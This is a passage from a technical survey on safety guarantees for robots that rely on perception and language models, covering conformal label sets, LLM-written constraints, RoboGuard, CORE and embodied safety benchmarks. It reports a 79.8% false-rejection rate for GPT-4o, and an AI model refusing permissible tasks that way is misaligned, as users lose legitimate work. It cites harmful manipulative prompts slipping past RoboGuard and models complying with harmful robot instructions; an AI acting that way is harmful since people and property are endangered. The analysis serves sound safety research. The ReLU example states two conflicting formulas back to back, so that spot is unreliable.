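Every run ends with the robot succeeding, failing or getting stuck. Raising the coverage of the predicted sets from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95% it seldom got stuck and completed more runs than with an ordinary shield that relies on a single estimate, but at the higher settings it completed fewer. Part of the drop in failures is trivial, because a stuck robot can't leave the taxiway.

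The paper's theorem gives a global guarantee, one that covers a whole run. If every action passes the shield, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

The theorem assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, never gets stuck and always perceives its state correctly. Scarbro and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't apply to the taxiing robot. The bound is also loose. With λ = 0.1, the strictest setting in the case study, it comes to 96% after 30 steps. λ would have to be about 0.0017 to bring it down to 5%.

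For imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a weaker, local guarantee about one action at a time. After an allowed action, with probability at least 1 − α, some controller could still keep the risk below λ if perception were perfect from then on. The abstract presents this guarantee as a result of the construction, but the body describes it as a goal. It would follow easily if the calibration images came from the states that the shielded robot visits, but they came from random positions on the taxiway, and the shield changes where the robot goes. They propose to collect new images with the shield running, recalibrate and repeat, and leave to future work whether this would establish the guarantee.

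Even a proven local guarantee would bound the error rate only per image. If 5% of images produced a set that excluded the true state, and these errors were independent, 79% of 30-step runs would include at least one such error. The room score of Dixit and colleagues avoids this accumulation because a single score covers every sampled view, but it requires a 75 cm margin.

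## When an object is given the wrong label

If the software places the laptop 2 cm too far to the left, the column above it that the cup of water must avoid also shifts by 2 cm, and a 2 cm margin covers the error. But if the software labels the laptop "book" and the generated rules allow water above books, there is no column, and a 3 cm margin around the laptop still lets the cup pass 20 cm above the keyboard. To replace the missing column, the margin would have to reach the top of the arm's workspace.

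Label errors can also change the constraint abruptly, whereas distance errors change it gradually. If the laptop's similarity is 0.271 for "book" and 0.270 for "laptop", a slight change in lighting can reverse the order and switch the forbidden region between a full column and a thin slab. The Lipschitz margins of Dean and colleagues require a limit on how fast the constraint changes with the error, and no such limit exists where the constraint jumps.

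An object with the wrong label may still be protected by luck. Brunke and colleagues tested a scene with books but no laptop, and the generated rules restricted the cup of water there too. In that system, a laptop mislabeled "book" might therefore have been protected, though one mislabeled "place mat" might not.

### Where wrong labels come from

One cause of wrong labels is that the system must choose from a fixed list of names. Kassab, Morin and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenLex3D* that tests with a short list make a map look better than it is, because they limit its answers to valid labels. Their benchmark uses lists of 1,000 to 3,000 words for 23 indoor scenes, and four people labelled each object. It sorts near misses by cause. A map may label a pillow "tree" because a tree is printed on it, label glasses "goggles" because the two look alike, or give an object the name of its neighbour.

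When an object is given a neighbour's label, the cause is often bad segmentation. Kassab and colleagues found that methods that build objects by merging image regions, as Brunke and colleagues' software does, tend to merge small objects. If the software merges a phone with the book under it and labels both "book", the phone's constraint disappears, even though the fitted shape encloses every point. Bad segmentation can also split an object. If the software separates the laptop's screen and labels it "picture", only the keyboard still has a column above it.

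Taking more images may not correct a wrong label, because a network that mistakes a closed laptop for a book from one angle will probably do so from the next. Many mapping systems combine views by multiplying the probabilities that each view gives to a label, which is correct only if the errors in different views are independent. *On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes 50 nearby views that each give one label 51% and another 49%. Multiplying these probabilities gives 88% for the first label, although the later views may add no information, while averaging them gives 51%. A survey, *Semantic Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (2025), still lists the multiplication method, called the Bayesian update, among the popular ones.

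Improving a network's confidence estimates on single images doesn't fix the estimates in the fused map. For one network, Marques and colleagues reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on images from 0.124 to 0.114, but the gap in the fused map only fell from 0.451 to 0.450. Tuning the network for the fused map reduced that gap to 0.176.

Finally, a correct label can omit the property that matters. "Cup" is right for both a full cup and an empty one, but only the full one has to stay out of the column above the laptop. A benchmark of nouns can't detect this omission. The system would need separate labels for "cup of water" and "empty cup", and its perception model would have to tell them apart, which is hard if the camera can't see into the cup.

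### Keeping every plausible label

The main remedy is to keep a set of plausible labels for each object and enforce the strictest constraint that any of them implies. If the set contains the true label, the enforced constraint is at least as strict as the correct one. Conformal prediction can make the set large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a wheeled robot that has to stay 4 m from people, 2 m from trucks, 1 m from cars and 0.5 m from trees. The map divides the ground into cells 1 m wide, and the planner adds 1 m to each distance in case an object fills its whole cell. Suppose the map gives one cell these probabilities: tree 0.60, car 0.20, truck 0.12, person 0.06 and free space 0.02. The table shows the result for different cut-offs.

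| Lowest probability kept | Labels in the set | Distance from the cell's centre | Ground closed to the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | tree | 1.5 m | 7 m² |
| 0.15 | tree, car | 2 m | 13 m² |
| 0.10 | tree, car, truck | 3 m | 28 m² |
| 0.05 | tree, car, truck, person | 5 m | 79 m² |
| 0.01 | all five | 5 m | 79 m² |

A larger set of labels reduces the space the robot can use only if it adds a stricter label. Adding "person", which has a probability of 6%, closes off another 50 m², while adding "free space" has no effect.

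The simulated test sites measured 70 m by 25 m and had nine trees each. If each tree fills one cell and its label set contains only "tree", the trees close off at most 64 m² to the robot, or under 4% of the site. If every set also contains "person", they close off up to 707 m², or 40%. Adding "person" would also close the 6 m wide passage between two trees 9 m apart.

### Conformalized semantic maps

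The cut-off can't come from the map's own probabilities, because they don't match the true frequencies. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrate it with a worst-case score for each environment, much like the room score in *Perceive With Confidence*:

s = max over paths, time steps and observed cells of (1 − p(true label)).

If a person stands behind a tree and the map at some moment assigns "person" a probability of only 3% in that cell, the whole environment scores at least 0.97. Sorting the scores of the calibration environments gives a threshold ŝ. In a new environment, the software keeps every label whose probability is at least 1 − ŝ.

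The first result is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the label set of every observed cell contains the true label at every time step, whichever path the robot takes. A theorem extends this to the mission, so with the same probability the robot reaches its goal and keeps the required distance from every object on the way. If the sets leave no route open, the robot first moves towards cells with several possible labels so that new images can narrow down those labels.

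The theorem assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the calibration environments, that nothing in them moves, and that the robot knows its own position. The sensor must see in all directions to at least the largest required distance, and return a measurement for every occupied cell within range. Exploration must succeed after finitely many attempts, and the planner must find a route if one exists. The theorem therefore still applies when the map labels a person "tree", but not when the sensor returns no measurement for that person.

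The researchers approximated the maximum over all paths by using ten paths in each of 50 calibration environments, then tested the planner in 61 new environments. The table compares it with two simpler planners, one that takes the most likely label for each cell and one that builds sets from the map's uncalibrated probabilities.

| Planner | Target | All sets correct | Mission completed | Path length |
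|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |

The 93.4% is about one environment short of its target, which chance easily explains. As in the rooms full of chairs, some errors in the map did no harm, so missions succeeded more often than the sets were correct. The simpler planners failed mostly on partly hidden objects. In one case, trees hid part of a person, and both planners treated the person's cell as a tree. The calibrated set contained "tree", "person" and "free space", so the robot kept its distance.

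Calibration accounts for the overconfidence that Marques and colleagues describe but does not remove it. If fusing the views pushes the true label's probability down to 0.001 in a single cell, that environment scores 0.999. If many environments score that high, the threshold rises until almost every cell keeps almost every label. The guarantee still holds, but the robot may not find a route.

When the researchers placed one to ten trees at random and simulated dusk and dawn, the share of environments with correct sets fell from 90.2% to 80.3%, but 93.4% of missions still succeeded. They also drove a real robot among people, cars, motorcycles and trees, using the simulated calibration data. They report path lengths of 24 to 26 m for these tests but no success rate.

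### CoSMO and labels learned on the way

A fixed list of five classes isn't enough for a home, where a robot keeps meeting new kinds of objects. *CoSMO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the list grow while the robot moves. Its map is an overhead grid of 10 cm cells. Each occupied cell stores an embedding from a vision-language model instead of a label, so the software can compare cells it has already mapped with words added to the list later.

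A safety dictionary assigns each label l a required distance D(l). An upper bound D̄ must be at least as large as every D(l), including those for labels the robot has not encountered yet. In the main experiments, D was 0.5 m for tables, 0.4 m for cabinets and chests of drawers, 0.3 m for showers, 0.2 m for television screens and zero for 16 other categories, so D̄ was 0.5 m. The bound determines how far the robot has to look. If the robot moves at most 10 cm per step, every object whose margin it could enter on its next step lies within 0.6 m, and the software calibrates the labels in that neighbourhood.

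The dictionary starts empty. An expert, either a person or a larger model running elsewhere, returns the true label and required distance for every cell in the neighbourhood after a delay of τ steps. The software adds new labels to the dictionary and never changes or removes an entry, so an expert's mistake about a distance stays there.

A cell's score is the cosine distance between its embedding and its true label's embedding, and the neighbourhood's score S is the largest cell score. A cell's set contains every label in the dictionary within a threshold Q of the cell's embedding, and the planner uses the largest distance in that set. Probabilities would not work because they must add up to one, so each new label lowers the probabilities of the others and makes the old threshold invalid. In a test with one to four labels, coverage fell from 100% to 0% for a probability-based method but stayed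 near 90% for CoSMO.

The software adjusts Q whenever expert labels arrive. It checks whether the current Q would have covered the neighbourhood from τ steps earlier, sets err to 0 if so and to 1 if not, and updates

α_new = α_old + γ(α − err).

The new Q is set so that a fraction 1 − α_new of past scores fall below it. With the paper's settings, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, one miss lowers α_old by 0.045 and one success raises it by 0.005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

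### Safe on average, but not at each step

After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from 10% by at most 19/T if the adjustment starts at 0.1. After 500 steps, it lies between 6.2% and 13.8%. This holds for any sequence of scenes and any delay, but only for the old neighbourhoods that the expert has labelled. For the neighbourhood the robot is in now, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker bound. The long-run average probability that the robot is too close to some object is at most

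α + τΔ + 2ε,

where Δ limits how much the distribution of scores can change in one step and ε limits the effect of dependence between steps. If Δ and ε are both 0.01 and the labels arrive five steps late, the bound is 17%. With a delay of 100 steps it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

The paper also has a theorem on "per-step semantic safety". If the sets in the neighbourhood are all correct with probability 1 − α′ at a given step, and the robot is outside every margin, then it is too close to an object with probability at most α′. But the theorem assumes this coverage at the given step, while the adaptive calibration provides it only on average across steps. The misses could all fall on the steps when the robot passes a hazard. Sundarsingh and colleagues make a much stronger statement, in which 90% is the probability that a whole mission goes well.

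The average guarantee also requires the robot to detect every obstacle, its camera to cover the whole neighbourhood, the expert to be right, and the dictionary to already contain the true label of every nearby object.

Wang and colleagues ran 2,195 simulated episodes in scanned buildings. An episode ended as soon as the robot came too close to an object.

| Margin around obstacles | Goal reached | Came too close |
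|---|---|---|
| Geometry only | 11.3% | 25.5% |
| From the most similar label | 18.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.5 m around everything | 8.7% | 8.9% |
| CoSMO, dictionary starts empty | 13.8% | 9.8% |
| CoSMO, dictionary complete from the start | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| CoSMO, object detector as the expert | 16.5% | 10.5% |

The abstract reports a 61.6% reduction, from 25.5% to 9.8%, but the geometric baseline also uses a different obstacle detector. The fairer comparison is with using the most similar label, where CoSMO lowers the rate from 13.1% to 9.8% but also reaches fewer goals. A 0.5 m margin around everything was about as safe as CoSMO, and the main benefit of the label sets was that they left more routes open.

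The 10% target applies to the share of steps with a wrong set, while the 9.8% is a share of episodes, so the 9.8% doesn't confirm that the target was met. When the researchers varied the coverage target on a subset of 330 episodes, the robot came too close in 9.1% of episodes with a target of 20%, 8.2% with 80% and 10.3% with 90%. If missing labels caused most of the remaining violations, the higher targets should have clearly reduced them. Something else, perhaps obstacles missing from the map, probably accounts for many of them.

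On a real four-legged robot, the most similar label was correct 58% of the time, and the label sets contained the true label 90.7% of the time. In 30 trials, the robot reached its goal 14 times and came too close to an object five times.

### When the right label is not in the vocabulary

A prediction set can't contain a label that isn't on the list of known labels. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that if p is the probability that a new object's label never occurred in the data, standard sets have a guaranteed coverage of only 1 − α − p, and their coverage can't exceed 1 − p.

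The probability p that an object's label is missing from the labelled examples can be estimated as the share of examples whose label occurs exactly once. If an engineer has labelled 400 objects and 12 of the labels occur once, p is about 3%, and label sets designed to include the true label 95% of the time are guaranteed to do so only about 92% of the time. Xie and colleagues restore the 95% with a "joker", a placeholder for all unseen labels. The software adds the joker to a set unless a statistical test shows that the object probably has a known label. The guarantee requires exchangeable examples, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and the objects along a robot's route may not meet this condition.

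The joker does not indicate how dangerous the object is, so a planner would have to give it a distance. The obvious choice is to treat an unknown object as a member of the most hazardous class. CoSMO, by contrast, gives an object no margin beyond its geometry by default when no label in the dictionary is within the threshold. This partly explains why the robot reached more goals when the dictionary started empty than when it was complete, since it could pass through narrow gaps before the objects beside them were identified.

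Wang and colleagues tested three margins for objects with an empty set, using the same 330 episodes.

| Margin for an empty set | Came too close, no delay | Came too close, delay of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 0.2 m | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 m | 10.9% | 11.8% |

The largest margin did not make the robot safer, but the test was unlikely to show a benefit because the expert taught the robot the five hazards so quickly that the fallback had almost nothing to prevent. Without a delay, no violation involved a hazard still missing from the dictionary, and with the delay only two did in each setting.

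In theory, the 0.5 m fallback extends the guarantee to every object with an empty set, but it doesn't help if an unknown object resembles a known one. An aquarium might need a margin of 0.5 m but look enough like a television screen to get the set {television screen}, which has a margin of 0.2 m. Raising the coverage makes this more likely, because a larger threshold leaves fewer sets empty. The fallback also requires D̄ to be large enough for unlisted objects.

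### From distances to "above"

Both planners keep a robot at a distance from objects on a flat map, and neither paper considers an arm or a relation such as "above". But the coverage result of Sundarsingh and colleagues concerns only labels, so the idea also applies to arms and such relations. If the laptop's set is {book, laptop, tray}, the software can enforce the rules for all three labels. The constraint on the column above the laptop then applies whenever the set contains "laptop". If the held object also has a set, such as {cup of water, empty cup}, the filter would treat a cup with unknown contents as full.

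If an object has several possible labels, the filter can enforce the largest distance any of them requires, since a robot that stays 4 m away also stays at least 1 m away. Spatial relations can't generally be combined this way. If one label forbids the space above an object and another forbids the space below it, neither is stricter, so the filter has to enforce both. These extra constraints make the quadratic program more likely to have no solution. The language model also has to answer more questions. With three possible labels for each of 16 objects and two for the held object, the 192 questions about positions in the cluttered scene become 1,152.

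A phone and a book merged into one object have no single true label, so calibration needs a unit other than the object. The grid maps avoid this problem by labelling each cell separately. An arm's software could similarly raise a narrow column above each small patch whose label set contains "laptop". But the worst-case score would then be taken over thousands of patches, and one patch with a bad score could enlarge all the sets.

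The fallback for unknown objects is also harder to apply on a table. No single spatial relation is the most hazardous, so the software would have to forbid all 12 positions around an unknown object, including the space the gripper must enter to pick it up.

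## When a language model writes the rules

Even if every object on the table has the right label, the language model still has to turn the labels into rules, and this can go wrong in three ways. A rule may not mean what its author intended, the list may lack a rule that the scene needs, or a rule may be right but the region the software builds from it may be too small to prevent the harm. A missing rule is the hardest error to find because nobody wrote down the hazard it would cover.

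### What a formal check can establish

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guard for mobile robots whose plans come from a language model. A person first writes a few general rules, such as "do not physically harm anyone". GPT-4o then uses these rules and the robot's map of objects and regions to write specific constraints in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, G(!goto(person_1)), where G means "always" and ! means "not", forbids the robot from ever driving to person_1.

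The software translates the robot's plan into the same language and feeds it, one action at a time, to a finite-state machine. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the constraints and the robot may carry it out. Otherwise the software discards the plan and follows the constraints alone.

Software can check that a constraint is a well-formed formula, that all the constraints can be satisfied at once, and that a given plan satisfies them. RoboGuard's guarantee depends on the last check. Ravichandran and colleagues state that the resulting plan always meets the definition of safety given by the generated constraints, but that this helps only if those constraints match the designer's understanding of safety.

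One of their own examples shows how a formula can pass every check and still miss its purpose. GPT-4o reasoned that the robot should not block a doorway and must leave immediately if it goes there. It then wrote

G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1))),

where the arrow means "if ... then". But F sets no deadline. A robot that blocks the doorway for an hour and then leaves satisfies the formula.

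A person who compares the formula with the explanation can find this error. If the model omits a rule, there is nothing to compare, and an empty list passes all the checks. In one RoboGuard experiment, the map initially contained no people, so GPT-4o produced no constraints and the robot could explore freely. When the robot detected a person and added them to the map, GPT-4o wrote a rule that kept the robot away from them. This worked because somebody had already written a general rule about harming people. The other two general rules told the robot to respect privacy and avoid hazardous areas. None of the three mentioned damage to property, so a model could follow them all without writing a rule to protect a laptop.

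The quality of the constraints also depends on whether the model writes out its reasoning first. When Ravichandran and colleagues removed this step from GPT-4o, the share of harmful requests that got past RoboGuard rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. They attribute the increase to worse constraints, since the automaton enforces whatever it receives. In the doorway scene, the version without reasoning left out the rule about the person and banned the doorway altogether. These tests used prompts designed to manipulate the planner, so the percentages don't measure how often the model errs in ordinary use.

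### How many rules a model misses

Researchers need a reference list to measure how many rules a language model misses. Brunke and colleagues wrote a list of over 50 rules and compared it with those generated by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Precision is the share of generated rules that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the model generates.

| Prompting | Precision | Recall |
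|---|---|---|
| One prompt for all the rules | 29% | 78% |
| A separate prompt for each rule | 60% | 99% |

In a set of scenes that needs 50 rules, the single prompt would produce 39 of them, plus about 95 unnecessary ones. Separate prompts would produce nearly all 50, plus about 33 unnecessary ones. For safety, including the needed rules (recall) matters more than leaving out unnecessary ones (precision).

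The 99% figure is probably too high for new scenes, because Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on the validation data. The reference list also limits what the figure measures. A sensible rule from the model counts as an error if the researchers didn't think of it, and a hazard missing from both the list and the model's rules isn't counted at all.

Even a perfect score on 50 cases would be weak evidence. Suppose the model misses each needed rule with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets all 50 right with probability (1 − p)^50. Setting this to 5% gives

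p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%,

so at 95% confidence, 50 successes still allow a miss rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, a scene that needs ten rules would lack at least one of them 45% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, the model would have to pass 299 cases without a miss, and for 0.1% it would have to pass 2,995. Real test cases are also less independent than this calculation assumes. A model that knows not to carry water above a laptop almost certainly knows the same about a tablet, so the second case adds little.

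Only some newer models do better. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models that receive an image of the scene and the robot's instruction. The models answered an ordinary prompt in one version, and in the other they had to choose from predefined functions such as "avoid_above" and fill in the two objects. The table shows the share of hazards each model missed.

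| Model | Ordinary prompt | Predefined functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% |

The functions made the output easier to turn into geometry, but they raised the miss rate for four of the seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from almost no misses to nearly one in four. Recall therefore depends on the prompt and output format as well as the model, and an engineer who changes any of them has to measure it again.

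### Why a majority vote can be wrong

The majority vote that Brunke and colleagues use reduces errors that vary from one answer to the next. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time.

But suppose the model answers the same nine questions out of ten correctly every time and always gets the tenth wrong, perhaps because it doesn't associate the two objects with danger. A single answer is again wrong 10% of the time, and so is the majority of five answers. If the model misses a hazard in 60% of its answers, voting makes things worse, because the majority misses it 68% of the time.

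The software could instead forbid a position if the model flags it as unsafe in any of the five answers. It would then miss the same hazard only 8% of the time, but it would also create more unnecessary rules. A harmless position that the model flags in 10% of its answers would be forbidden 41% of the time.

Conformal prediction is one way to choose the cut-off. Suppose people write complete rule lists for 400 scenes, and the model answers every question about each scene several times. Each scene is scored by its least-supported needed rule, the one that the fewest answers called for. For an error rate of 5%, the software sets the cut-off so that at most 19 of the 400 scenes have a needed rule below it. For a new scene from the same source, the probability is then at least 95% that the list contains every rule those people would have written.

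This only works if each needed rule appears in at least some of the model's answers. If 20 or more of the scenes contain a needed rule that appears in none of the answers, the cut-off falls to zero, and the software has to forbid all 12 positions around every object. Calibration would thus show that the model misses some rules, but not which ones it has missed in a new scene.

The same idea applies to translating language into logic. The software could keep several candidate formulas for one instruction and enforce them all, with a cut-off chosen so that the set contains the right formula 95% of the time. That would guard against an error like the doorway formula, but not against a missing instruction.

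### Who has to think of the hazard

The proposed remedies differ mainly in who has to think of the hazard. In *From Words to Safety*, the user does. GPT-4o only fills in a form with fields for the type of constraint, the object, the distance to keep and two speed limits. *From Words to Safety* tested 12 instructions five times each. GPT-4o filled in the form correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight, so it never produced a wrong rule without warning. Repeating an instruction adds little evidence, though, and getting no errors on 12 different instructions is still consistent with an error rate of up to 22%. The form makes it easier to get a rule right, but it doesn't help if the user never thinks to mention the laptop.

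A library lets the robot reuse rules for hazards that somebody thought of earlier. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, tested one with 93 rules. People can review such a library in advance, but the software still has to select the rules that apply. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, a small neural network found 37.5% of the applicable rules, and 40.2% of the rules it selected applied. It selected exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases. Selecting the rules whose wording most resembled the task and scene did worse, finding 24.3% of the applicable rules.

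Wu and colleagues therefore add an inspector, a vision-language model that reviews each plan before the robot acts. It can reject the plan and supply missing rules, which enter the library once another model approves them. The best of three inspectors made the right decision on 97.7% of 390 samples, but its complete correction matched the reference for only 67.1% of the bad plans it caught. In a test of the whole system that began without feedback from the test scenes, people judged the final plan safe and complete in three of the first ten scenes and five of the last ten. In two of the groups of ten in between, only two plans passed.

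Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, have the model identify the hazards. Their system, CORE, repeatedly sends a mobile robot's camera images to a vision-language model, which labels regions such as "on the floor" as safe and "around the wet-floor sign" as unsafe. CORE then subtracts the unsafe regions from the safe ones and treats only what remains as safe. This is stricter than a list of prohibitions, because a surface the model doesn't label is never treated as safe. However, if the model labels the floor as safe and misses the sign, CORE still treats the wet patch as safe.

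In simulation, CORE handled 93.3% of the tasks that led the robot towards a contextual hazard, such as an area closed off by cones. When a language model wrote the rules beforehand, without seeing the scene, the figure was 16.6%. On 100 separate images, CORE's vision-language model succeeded on 85% of the unsafe regions and took 4.1 seconds per image. Some of the simulation failures happened because the model recognised the hazard too late.

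CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee. If the model detects an unsafe region in each image independently with probability at least m, the chance that it misses the region in all k images is at most (1 − m)^k. With m = 0.85 and three images, this is about 0.3%. Independence is as doubtful here as it was for labels from neighbouring views, so the researchers choose m conservatively and reserve a third of the permitted risk (10% of trips may be unsafe) for hazards that the model can't recognise at all.

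The guarantee thus assumes that no more than 3.3% of environments and contexts contain a hazard that the model keeps missing. An 85% success rate on separate images does not show whether this is true, since some or all of the other 15% could be such hazards. The 93.3% success rate in simulation is consistent with the guarantee but can't confirm it, because 28 successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 78% and 99%.

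Finally, a person can approve the rules before the robot moves. The form in *From Words to Safety* is short enough to read, and Wu and colleagues' system requests human help after three rejected plans. A person can easily judge whether a rule on the screen is sensible. Neither experiment tests whether people notice a missing rule, which is harder. Listing every object without a rule might help, because someone who knows the robot is carrying water would likely notice "phone: no restrictions".

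### Refusing a task and listing its hazards

Many safety tests for robots that run on language models measure whether the model refuses a harmful instruction. Writing a complete list of constraints is a different task, because the model must identify every hazard, whereas it needs to identify only one to refuse. If a scene has four hazards and the model identifies each independently with probability 80%, it identifies at least one of them 99.8% of the time but all four only 41% of the time.

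Refusal is also the wrong response when a safe path exists. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues first ask the model whether to reject the task, as it should if told to put a metal cup in a microwave. If the model accepts, they then ask which hazards the robot has to avoid on the way. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o had a false rejection rate of 79.8%. Despite this caution, it missed a quarter of the hazards.

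The RoboHarm benchmark shows that a model that can recognize a hazard in text may not take it into account when controlling a robot. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven models five harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but 19% when they controlled a simulated robot arm from camera images.

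Recognising the objects was only part of the problem. When the models had to describe a robot's plan in text, they refused the burner task 51 times out of 70, putting a screwdriver in a toaster 53 times and putting a power bank in water 68 times. When they had the same list of objects but controlled the arm, they never refused any of the three. On the real robot, the models went ahead with the burner task in 174 runs and did not mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them.

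These results favour asking the model about hazards separately, before the robot moves, as Brunke and colleagues do to generate their rules. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tested such a check with GPT-6 Astra. In its normal control loop, the model refused none of 15 harmful trials. The separate check would have stopped all 15 and none of the harmless trials. But the trials covered only three household tasks, and even if all 15 were independent, the check could still miss up to 18% of harmful cases.

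The RoboRisk benchmark in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of the cup and the laptop. In one task, the robot has to put a cup on a coaster, and the instruction doesn't mention the laptop in between. Across all 92 simulated tasks, Gemini 4 Argon caused actual or potential harm in 9.1% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 11.2% and GPT-6 Luna in 61.2%. The models did poorly on tasks with an unmentioned hazard along the way, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that models rarely plan for safety without an explicit policy. However, the harm rate doesn't measure missing rules, because a robot can avoid the laptop by luck, and GPT-6 Luna caused some of its harm by moving clumsily.

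Zhu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that doesn't need a complete list in advance. A person writes a general safety policy, and a second model uses it to judge the instruction and each proposed action against the current camera images. When the robot was about to carry water over the laptop, the second model rejected the route and the planner found a way around. With the safeguard, GPT-6 Astra caused no harm in 276 simulated runs, three for each task. On a physical robot, four models each caused no harm in 13 runs, which is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 21% for any one of them. The second model has to recognise each hazard as it comes up. Once a longer movement has begun, it checks only when the gripper is about to open or pour, so it can't provide the continuous guarantee of a barrier function.

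Judging a hazard from images also requires locating objects, which current models often fail to do. *WAtcher* (2026) tested ten models on whether the next second or so of a robot's motion would cause a hazardous event. Without training for the task, the best reached 73.0% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. In questions about a knife and a hand, the models' answers depended on the knife rather than on the hand's position. This suggests using the language model to identify which two things are dangerous together and leaving the distance between them to the filter.

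Other benchmarks measure related skills. According to *EmbodiSafety* (2026), ASIMOV examines whether models follow rules and perceive danger. *EmbodiSafety* itself scores whether a model recognises a hazard separately from how it responds, and found safety deficiencies across 16 models. *SayDo* (2026) uses ordinary instructions that don't name the hazard and compares how a model behaves in chat with how it behaves when controlling a robot. A high score on such tests would show that a model knows many hazards, but not that it lists every hazard in a given kitchen.

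### From a correct rule to a region

Even if the list is correct and complete, a region can be too small to prevent the harm, as in the earlier example of water spilling from a moving cup.

Some rules can't be expressed with the available geometry. For example, a nurse might tell a robot to be quiet around a patient's bed. The form in *From Words to Safety* has no field for noise, so GPT-4o has to turn the instruction into a distance or a speed limit, neither of which stops the robot from beeping.

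In other cases, the details of the construction matter. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues extend the laptop's points upwards into a pillar, count the points in small cells and smooth the result into a density ρ. The boundary of the forbidden region lies where the density equals

ρ_ref = β × (median density of the pillar's points),

with β between 0 and 1. If β is 1, about half of the pillar's own points have a density below ρ_ref and count as outside the region. If the sparsest points at the edge have 30% of the median density, β must be at most 0.3 to include them all.

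Their software also accounts for the size of the held object, which Brunke and colleagues' filter leaves out. It draws a box around the mug and checks the box's corners, face centres and centre. This catches a rim hanging over the laptop, but could miss a forbidden region narrow enough to fit between the points, such as the one above a charging cable.

CORE builds its "around" regions by enlarging the object in the camera image. If the software always adds the same number of pixels, the physical margin in each new image shrinks as the robot approaches the hazard. For a camera with 640 pixels across a 70° view, 50 pixels correspond to about 44 cm at 4 m and 11 cm at 1 m.

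Engineers can find these errors before the robot enters a home, because the software builds each spatial relation in a fixed way. To test "above", an engineer can spill water from a cup while the arm moves at top speed, measure how far from the cup the water lands, and widen the column by that distance.

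## What can be proved about the neural networks themselves

The methods described so far treat the perception and language models as black boxes and measure their errors on examples. Neural-network verification uses a network's weights to try to prove a statement about every input in a specified set, including untested inputs.

### Every input in a stated set

A verifier takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a description of a bad output. It searches for an input that meets the condition and makes the network produce the bad output. If it proves that no such input exists, the network is guaranteed to avoid that output on every input that meets the condition.

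Suppose a tiny network computes the cup's approach speed v in m/s from the gap d in metres:

v = 3·ReLU(d) − ReLU(d − 0.1).

Suppose a network sets a robot's speed in m/s to v = ReLU(3d) − ReLU(d − 0.1), where d is the gap in metres and ReLU(a) equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise. An engineer wants a proof that v never exceeds 0.55 m/s for gaps from 0 to 0.2 m. Bounding each term separately only shows that v is at most 0.6 m/s, because the first term can reach 0.6 while the second is bounded below by zero. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the range at 0.1 m, where the second ReLU switches on. Below that point v = 3d, which is at most 0.3 m/s, and above it v = 2d + 0.1, which is at most 0.5 m/s, so the limit holds over the whole range.

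Each ReLU in a network is either active or inactive, so a network with 64 ReLUs has up to 2⁶⁴ combinations (about 18 billion billion), though good verifiers can rule out most of them in groups. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) note in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that verification is NP-complete in general and that existing verifiers handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model.

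A faster verifier would still need a formal definition of the inputs. Two inequalities define "all gaps from 0 to 0.2 m", but "all point clouds of a laptop" has no such definition. A program that could decide whether a point cloud belongs to that set would be a perfect laptop detector, because it would have to accept every model, lid angle, viewpoint and pattern of missing points, and reject similar objects such as closed books.

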